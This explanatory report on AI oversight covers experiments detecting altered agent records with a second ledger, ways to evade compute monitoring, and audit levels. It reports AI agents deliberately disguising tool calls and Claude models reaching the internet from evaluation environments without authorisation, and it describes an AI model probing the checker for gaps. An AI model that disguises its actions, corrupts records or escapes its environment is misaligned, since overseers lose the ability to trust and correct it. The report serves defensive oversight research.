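Sonnet named the fault in 91% of the first 140 runs when given the record, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. None of them exceeded 17% when given only the final code. This comparison exaggerates the record's contribution, because readers who received the record also received the failing test and the code changes. With only those two items, Sonnet reached 64% and DeepSeek 39%. But Sonnet also reached 91% with the record and neither of those items, so the record does help. Five volunteers read one record for each of the 14 tasks, and a majority of them named the fault in 11.

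The readers were much worse at judging their own evidence. Sonnet classed 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were corroborated under the rule. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Sonnet's gap on those runs would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations from the first set of runs were witnessed, partly because the two added items were the only outside material available by design. Those items show what was wrong with the code and how it changed, but the account of what the agent did in between came from the harness.

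Readers often missed alterations:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it flagged more than 40% of the clean records. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Gemini would flag about 9 of them and about 413 clean ones, while Sonnet would flag about 5 and about 52 clean ones. An auditor could use Sonnet's list to choose which records to check further, but would need other evidence to check them against.

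Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether the records from the aider test were faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called more of the honest records unfaithful (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). A stronger model might find more traces of tampering, but no reader can detect an omission if an honest run would have left the same record.

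For all 14 records with an invented statement, Sonnet quoted the statement as the agent's own report when the researchers asked only what happened in the run. It flagged all 14 when they asked whether the records were faithful. An auditor who uses AI to summarise logs should probably ask it separately whether the logs are credible.

### Comparing the record with a ledger

The researchers' sandbox (the closed environment in which the agents ran) kept its ledger at two points that the harness could not avoid. It logged every request to the model and every reply at one point, and every process that started and every file that changed at the other. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, much as a financial auditor tests for completeness and occurrence. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the record were additions or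 changes. The comparison needed a short set of rules for each record format, including exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

On the 28 false records from aider, the comparison found every omission and every invented statement. In a harder test, the checker read 115 altered records from the DeepSeek runs one at a time, without seeing the originals. It found 109 of the 115 alterations: all 28 changed entries, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 additions. The false-alarm rate is less certain. With the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the checker flagged 37 of 115 clean records. They wrote further exemptions after reading those records, and the number fell to one.

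The GPT-5.5 runs provide better evidence because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. The checker found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In 15 of those 84, it correctly reported tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. A rule that exempted too much could also produce zero false alarms, so the researchers compared 199 clean records, including these 84, with the ledger of a different run, and the checker flagged all of them.

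The researchers later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules. The checker found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms on clean records. The 52 include all eight omissions from one harness, but the scoring script the researchers had registered found only three of these because it could not properly read that harness's database. The same check found all eight once they had decoded the database.

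They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that the checker would miss. In 100 attempts, it never succeeded with newly written text, but it got 35 entries through by exploiting one gap in the rules. The researchers wrote a repair after the first 50 attempts. The repaired checker caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original rules had flagged none. An operator of such a system would have to expect further gaps of this kind.

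Giving the ledger to the AI readers did not help them much. On the first 140 runs, the rate at which they named the fault changed by two points or less, and much of what they quoted from the ledger was still the agent's own words. A ledger can prove that an agent said the tests had passed, but not that they had. The researchers did not ask the readers to look for alterations using the ledger, so the experiment does not show whether a person with both records would do as well as the program.

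### Faults outside both records

The comparison can only find differences between the two records, so it misses anything that neither contains. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed to both the model and its own record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, so comparing the harness's record with that log alone would have found no difference. The other part of the ledger, which recorded how the test process ended, exposed the false report in all 11 runs where this happened. Similarly, one of the two alterations the comparison missed in the GPT-5.5 runs affected a tool's final output, which never went back to the model.

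In a company, much more could happen outside the ledger, such as an agent acting through another machine or an employee making a decision in a meeting. The researchers enforced the ledger's boundary during the GPT-5.5 runs by closing every network route except the one through the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. But a company's agents typically need access to email, databases and outside services, each of which would need its own logging point.

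The tasks were also short and easy to record. A coding agent leaves text, commands and changed files, and a test shows whether the program works. There is no comparable trace of whether a developer ran the right safety evaluation or whether a manager considered its result. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often companies falsify records. It does show that a second record can expose many faults that careful readers miss.

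### Whether the ledger is a technical or an institutional remedy

These results could be an argument that oversight does not need institutions and that public bodies should spend their money on logging software. The ledger is itself a technical record, and it detected nearly all the alterations without an inspector, a regulator or anybody's testimony, while a panel of people reading the records found about a third. Its basic mechanism takes about 230 lines of code. The ledger needs to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, although it took up 2.78 times their size in the form the researchers stored.

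However, the ledger's value depends on who controls it. Dai and colleagues ran the sandbox themselves, and their main tests assume that its operator is honest. They acknowledge that the owner of the ledger's database could remove its protections and rewrite the ledger. A company that used such a ledger would normally own the database itself.

One check on a dishonest operator is to compare its ledger with the model provider's copies of each exchange. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. This check could work for a bank that uses another company's model. But when OpenAI tests its own model on its own computers, it is both the provider and the operator. Someone else would have to keep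 the ledger or a copy, and OpenAI would have to agree to this or be legally required to allow it.

Evidence that the record keeper's position matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. According to 3ie, which promotes the evaluation of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 plants and put 233 of them under new rules. Those plants were randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks of their reports. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

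Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and that the plants then reduced their pollution. The auditors in both groups were third parties, so that alone was not enough to ensure truthful reporting. Because the experiment changed appointment, payment and checking together, it does not show how much appointment alone contributed. The random checks also provided a second measurement, similar to what the ledger provides.

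In *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied China's introduction of automatic air-quality monitors, which was meant to counter suspected tampering by local authorities. They compared readings just before and after each city automated its monitoring. Reported concentrations of PM10, small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The machines evidently made a large difference, but they were introduced as part of a national campaign against pollution, so the study cannot separate their effect from that of the authority that imposed them.

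Outside record keepers can also lose their independence. Discussion slides from ABFER (2026), an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, describe a study of pollution monitoring in China in which a reform led to new collusion through procurement, followed by under-reporting. The same problem might arise if an AI company could choose which outside firm kept its ledger. The firm's independence would depend on who awards the contract and who can end it.

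Institutional oversight therefore solves only part of the problem. A company that wants to find accidental gaps, like those in SWE-agent's records, can run its own ledger without an outside body. An independent auditor who receives only the harness's log adds little, because the auditor, though perhaps more expert than the volunteers, also lacks a second account to check it against. Institutions matter most when the operator has a reason to hide something and someone must be able to place or obtain a record outside the operator's control.

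METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the breach of Hugging Face, shows an intermediate case. OpenAI supplied both main sources: a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR's team took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. They concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

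This was a real test of completeness, though it could not reveal anything missing from both sources. METR obtained the broader set of transcripts only after a draft of its report noted that the earlier set was incomplete. METR also estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls the agents had deliberately disguised, though the cases it found were small and obvious. It found no successful deletions of messages or transcripts but could not rule them out. An agent can therefore corrupt a record even if the company that supplies it is honest.

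Zhao and colleagues cite the 28 false records from aider and recommend guidance that every deployment name a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. A company may run the second writer itself, as in their email case, so a regulator that adopted this advice would also need to specify who controls that writer.

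## What measurements of computing power can and cannot show

For computing power, the outside record keeper could be the cloud company that rents out the chips or an inspector who clamps a meter around a power cable. Existing rules mostly use neither. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (the additions and multiplications that chips perform). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared policies in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check those figures.

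### Declared and undeclared uses

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which organisations with large clusters of AI chips would report which chips they own and what work they run on them, using technology that keeps their models and data confidential. An inspecting body, which the paper calls the verifier, would check that these reports are accurate and complete. The paper is mainly about agreements between states, and it covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

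Suppose a company declares that it used 20,000 chips at one site for three months to train a model. The verifier has to establish that this training really produced the model, and that the model, data and code follow the rules. To rule out undeclared uses, it also has to establish that the site did no other large-scale work in those months and that the company has no undeclared site. Together, these checks would cover every large use of chips.

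A financial auditor would call a declared training run that never happened a failure of occurrence, and an unreported run a failure of completeness. Baker and colleagues add that the whole arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator would choose the violation least likely to be detected.

### Chip features, network taps and sensors

Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers for these checks and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Each layer could in principle be sufficient on its own, but none of the technical ones is ready.

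The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips. One feature, secure boot, is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could then certify the code, data and model behind every job, which is a form of attested execution. This would give the most direct view of what the chips did, but it depends on hardware that the operator possesses and may try to break into. Such features have a mixed record. According to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

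A chip could also count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. A purpose-built meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

Network taps are separate devices that would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier would compare this sample with what the declared work should have produced. Nobody has yet worked out how to establish from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem". Tapping every connection of every chip would also mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. Taps between servers are easier to install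 but capture less, and even one of these could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the keys.

The remaining technical layer combines analog sensors, such as power meters, with *compute accounting*. The verifier estimates the total work the chips did and subtracts the declared work. The data centre would then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) put it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. To confirm the declared work, the verifier could pick random stretches of a training run, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Researchers have done only limited experiments on whether an operator could pass this test with results it never computed.

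The subtraction is hard because it depends on how efficiently the verifier assumes the chips were used. Suppose, as an invented example, that a cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The verifier has confirmed the declared training run and calculates that it would take 3 million chip-hours at the chips' theoretical top speed. Real training is slower. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator reaches 50% of top speed, the run accounts for 6 million chip-hours and leaves 1.2 million unexplained. But an honest operator who reached only about 42% would have needed all 7.2 million. Baker and colleagues would assume high efficiency to leave little room for undeclared work, and would offer technical help to honest operators who fall short of it. They expect this layer to suit situations where a relatively small undeclared fraction is not a major concern.

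Network taps and sensors also work only where someone has installed them, so they cannot reveal a hidden data centre. Some researchers have proposed chips that, wherever they are, stop working unless they regularly receive a licence, but making such chips tamper-proof is a major unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart think it more reliable to track the chips themselves, starting from the few factories that make them, than to search for secret buildings. Tracking chips relies mostly on inspection and supply-chain records, and measuring computation contributes little.

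### What cloud providers' records cover

Cloud providers already keep detailed records of their customers' chip use. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on providers' possible role in regulation, they need these records for billing, managing their machines and meeting service guarantees. The paper says that providers could probably also use them to distinguish customers who train a large model from those who run one for many users (*inference*), and to estimate how much computation a large job consumed. Ansari writes that the data providers collect include the type and number of chips, the chip-hours, the network layout, the power draw and the volume of network traffic. Of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey, using these records is the most immediately available form of monitoring.

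If an AI developer rents its chips, the provider's records are close to independent, and the provider would lose revenue on any chip-hour it failed to count. The records are less independent if the two companies have close financial ties, and not independent at all if a company such as Google trains a model on its own chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same duties to companies that use their chips only internally, which would close a legal loophole but would not make their records independent.

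Each provider's records also cover only its own business, so they do not show what a customer does with chips at another provider or in the customer's own buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that training methods that need less communication between chips make it more feasible to split a training run among several providers, and that this would be hard to notice unless the providers share information. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite an argument that such a run would be detectable, but only if each provider can tell what kind of work its own machines are doing. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates 20 mechanisms for overseeing AI models in use, similarly concludes that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that coverage falls when operators do not cooperate or when AI runs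 on local machines.

Governments have made limited use of these records so far. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report the training of large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted. A narrower rule (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To have an application considered case by case, the exporter must certify that the recipient will check its customers' identities, and must list remote users connected with eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. This list helps establish who has access to the chips, but not what they compute or how much.

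### How much undeclared work an energy total can rule out

A power meter could in principle measure the amount of computation without the operator's help, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could go unnoticed if a verifier knew the total energy a machine had used. The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. A meter cannot confirm the declared work, so the verifier has to check that separately, for example by re-running samples.

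The main difficulty is that the energy an operation uses depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers, on the numbers themselves and on the chip's voltage, none of which an outside meter records. The same reading can therefore come from different amounts of computation.

The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced. Let *h* be the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Suppose each declared operation costs between *r*₁ and *r*₂ units of energy, and each undeclared operation costs at least *u*. The *energy limit* on undeclared work, as a fraction of capacity, is then

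*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *u* + *s*,

where *s* allows for uncertainty about energy that goes into cooling, idling and other overhead. The difference *r*₂ − *r*₁ matters because the verifier cannot tell whether the declared work was cheap or expensive. If it was cheap, the energy that expensive work would have used could have gone into something else.

Undeclared work also has to fit on the machine. If it uses the same number format as the declared work, this *capacity limit* is 1 − *h*. The verifier cannot rule out undeclared work up to the smaller of the two limits.

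Suppose a cluster can perform 1,000 operations in a month and its operator declares 500. If we ignore overhead, the verifier knows only that each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy, and that each undeclared operation uses at least 1.0. The declared work could therefore use up to 750 units. If the meter shows 750, the cluster may have performed only the 500 declared operations at 1.5 units each, or it may have performed them at 1.0 unit each along with 250 undeclared operations. The energy limit on undeclared work is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.0, or 25% of capacity. The cluster had room for undeclared work equal to 50% of capacity, so the capacity limit does not reduce the 25% figure.

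Suppose the verifier re-runs some of the declared work and finds that it uses between 1.0 and 1.1 units of energy per operation. Honest work can then explain at most 550 units, and the unexplained share falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 1.0, or 5%. The meter hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from better knowledge of the declared work. Capacity would matter more on a busier cluster. With 90% of it declared and the original range of energy per operation, the energy limit would be 45%, but only 10% of the machine would be free.

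Kimpson and colleagues measured actual energy use on Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. In the number format they assumed for the declared work, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The least energy-intensive undeclared operation used about 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. In the worst case, when the declared work used 42% of capacity, there was room for undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole capacity. This figure can exceed 1 because the calculation measures capacity in the declared format, and the chip can perform operations in a simpler format up to twice as fast.

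The figure of 1.16 is above 1 partly because the calculation combines the worst value of every unknown, and it may be impossible for a real workload to reach them all at once. The researchers therefore also ran pairs of workloads that used the same total energy. In each pair, only one workload included undeclared work. The most undeclared work they fitted in was 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case on this hardware lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure leaves a large gap in the evidence.

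They then calculated how far the bound would fall if the verifier could do or assume more. Each row includes the conditions above it:

| Conditions | Undeclared work that the verifier cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power meter, and a check of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work, with the chip's clock speed and memory use observed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work is one of two measured types of AI computation | 0.071 |
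| The chips were active throughout | 0.059 |

The fall to 0.059 is large, but it depends on re-running the declared work, which a contract or law could entitle a verifier to do, and on observing the chip's clock speed, which affects the voltage and so the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of observing clock speed from outside the operator's control is currently deployable, and that without one the bound stays at about 1. A verifier with a meter, a full set of declarations and the right to re-run everything would therefore have gained little so far.

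The two lower rows depend on assumptions about the operator's conduct. Most of the reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that undeclared work would resemble particular AI computations, which use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. This is plausible for someone who wants to run a useful model, but the verifier cannot observe the undeclared work to confirm it. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips closely match the operator's. The researchers found differences of 2 to 3% among A100s of the same type and did not test other hardware.

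These results come from single chips, and the researchers read energy use from each chip's own counter. A meter on the power cable would also measure the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would widen the uncertainty. The researchers do not offer a formula for a whole data centre, where an operator can spread declared work across many machines. If the 0.059 figure held for a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would equal the full output of 5,900 chips, which would still be large-scale use by Baker and colleagues' standard of thousands of chips.

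### Recognising the kind of work

Some rules can be checked without measuring the total computing power used. For example, if an operator declares that a cluster only runs finished models for users, any amount of training there is a violation. During training, the chips repeatedly process data and then update the model, which produces a recognisable pattern in the electricity they draw.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these samples distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Four attempts to disguise training slowed the training down, and one of them reduced the detection rate to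 between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the rate to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari had achieved similar accuracy with readings from the chip's built-in sensors, although accuracy fell to about 43% for the hardest disguise. Built-in sensors are cheaper, since every chip already has them. But as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator's software reads them and could report invented or old values. An outside probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

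In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same type of chip and probe, but the detector learned only from recordings of declared work, which covered an idle chip and a model reading prompts and generating text. It flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in total. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Run continuously over a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson counted, with a median delay of three seconds.

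Electricity measurements can detect 99.9% of training windows yet leave more than a whole machine's capacity unexplained, because the detector and the energy calculation use different information. The energy calculation uses only the total, which contains no pattern over time. The supply-current detector uses that pattern but is designed to ignore the strength of the signal, so it cannot measure how much work the chip did. Hidden training, open training and undeclared non-AI work all received similar scores, so a higher score does not indicate more training or even a greater likelihood of training. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared.

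A company could declare a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold, and actually use 2 × 10²⁵. A detector of undeclared kinds of work would not flag this, because the company declared training. Unexplained energy use might expose the discrepancy, but it would not show whether the extra energy went into training or a weather simulation. Multiplying the time flagged as training by the chip's top speed would give an upper limit on the operations used for training, but only if every chip had a probe and the detector missed almost nothing.

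False alarms could also be a serious burden at that scale. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 had its own probe and the same rate applied, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on one event, and the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The experiment also used a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An operator that serves many models under changing demand would have far more kinds of work to declare and record.

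One meter for the whole facility would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site running one large job and eight smaller ones in the background. They looked for the alternation between computing and exchanging results, roughly once a second, that is typical of large training runs. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data and gave false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

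Hiding a training run from a cheap meter might be expensive, which could deter a company even if detection is imperfect. However, Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, not at a real data centre. The method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. It looks for training that keeps all the chips in step, so the results do not cover runs organised in other ways.

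Another weakness of recognition based on declared work is that someone must first record what that work looks like on the operator's own chips. In Kimpson's tests, when these recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. That failure was obvious, but if the recordings included training, the detector could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence unless the verifier knows that the original recordings contained no training. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the monitor with known training work. To witness them properly, the verifier must know what the chip is running at the time, so it needs some other form of access before the probe can provide reliable evidence.

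## Audit rights and what each level of access can detect

An outside auditor needs the company's consent or a legal right to witness a measurement, rerun a safety test or question an engineer. Audit rights come from statutes, public pledges, and contracts between developers and evaluators. These sources differ in who decides what the auditor may examine and in what happens if the company refuses.

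### Contracts, a pledge and a statute

Most outside examinations that go beyond public information are done under a contract. Developers negotiate these contracts one by one and keep most of the terms confidential, according to Brundage and colleagues. Sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was. The developer has a lot of influence over the scope, the timing and what the evaluator may publish. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

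If the developer refuses access that the contract does not promise, the evaluator can continue without it or withdraw. An evaluator that withdraws may lose its next contract, since evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. More uniform terms would make refusals easier to notice. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends a standard, AEF-1, under which evaluators choose their own methods, get enough technical access for the property they are testing, and never take payment that depends on the result. But a voluntary standard helps only if the developer agrees to it in the contract.

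The main pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

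The accord originally set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also arrive up to a month before the minimum standards exist, so at first they may have little to audit against.

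The companies largely decide the scope of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine them only narrowly and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the dates agreed in December do not supply the missing definitions. The auditor's task is also unclear. Mascellino describes an assessment of whether the controls work, whereas the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". An auditor could monitor model safety by testing models, without examining how the company makes decisions.

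The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word by refusing to cooperate. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Public embarrassment may still matter to companies that want customers and investors to trust them. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

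*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under such a duty, a company that refuses an audit breaks the law. But if a statute leaves the details to the contract between company and auditor, the company can still bargain over the audit's scope and over individual records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that future regulation may standardise the terms of the audits it requires, as regulation has done in other industries. Goyal and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, proposes federal audit requirements.

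### Four levels of assurance

"An independent auditor found no problems" can mean very different things depending on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents and interviews | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
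| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs; compute allocation and decision records; interviews in several departments | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Everything inside all models; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine any process or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, if the compute accounts are adequate | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties; compromised chip supply |
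| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; several audit teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The costs are loose estimates, and the lists of what auditors can detect are expert judgements. Nobody has based these lists on trials in which auditors at each level of access looked for planted faults, as Dai and colleagues did with altered agent records.

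The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-1 auditor of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could report finding no sign of a certain capability in three weeks of testing, but could hardly establish whether OpenAI had run every assessment it promised. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of OpenAI's own tests, read the release checklist and ask the staff who used it. The auditor would still assume that the sample was representative and that OpenAI was not actively deceiving anyone, so AAL-2, like AAL-1, is better at finding mistakes than fraud.

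At AAL-3, the auditor no longer assumes that the company is honest, but does assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. The auditor could conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, but this depends on compute accounting, which is far from ready, as the energy measurements by Kimpson and colleagues showed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

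There is little evidence that anyone has completed an audit above AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first such audits. METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face breach was too short and restricted to fit the description of AAL-2. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer, but an AAL-2 audit takes months and must cover practices across the company. Most contracts are confidential, so someone may have completed a deeper audit without announcing it.

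### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything in the audit and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating one part as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

Auditors may examine only a company's most visible or best-behaved system, a problem called *portfolio blindness*. A company might offer the public a well-guarded chatbot while its researchers use an internal model with much wider permissions. Several incidents in 2026 began in places that an audit of public products would not cover. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached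 beyond their test environments.

An audit can also become outdated when the system changes, a problem known as *configuration drift*. Suppose an auditor finds on Monday that a chatbot gives no useful help with cyberattacks, and on Thursday the company connects it to a tool that runs code. The underlying model is the same, but the finding may no longer hold. Loosening a filter or changing how requests are routed between models could have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate name the model version and settings it covers, and lapse when either changes materially. They also propose reviewing governance once or twice a year and monitoring the fast-changing settings automatically.

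A system built from safe parts is not always safe. A model may refuse to plan a break-in to a computer network when asked directly, but carry out each step if a program divides the work into harmless-looking tasks. An auditor who tested only the model's refusals would underestimate the danger. This error, called *non-compositional safety*, can also lead an auditor to overestimate a risk, because strong controls around a worrying model may keep the complete system fairly safe.

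The remaining error, *boundary mismatch*, concerns security. A company may check its users' identities, limit their requests and watch for abuse, but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly protected server. An auditor who examined only the public service would report good security. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

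Testing the same model more thoroughly would not correct these errors, except perhaps some of the drift. The auditor has to know what else the company runs, how its systems fit together and who may change them.

### Findings that need more than the model

Unlimited access to a model, including its weights, allows an auditor to study what the model can do. Many of the claims that regulators and customers care about concern what people at the company did:

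| Claim the auditor wants to check | Evidence needed besides access to the model |
|---|---|
| The version tested is the one customers use | Deployment settings, and a statistical comparison with the deployed system |
| The company ran its promised tests and reported them fairly | Samples of the testing logs, and a rerun of some of the tests |
| Managers followed the release rules | Release checklists, records of decisions and of concerns that staff escalated, and interviews |
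| The company has no other large model | Accounts of all its computing power, and a way to check that they are complete |

Duball relays a *New York Times* report that shows why the third claim needs records of decisions. According to the newspaper, OpenAI staff raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face breach, and the company ignored them. In internal emails, executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. No experiment on the model could have revealed those emails. An auditor with the right to read decision records might have found them before the breach, if the company had handed them over.

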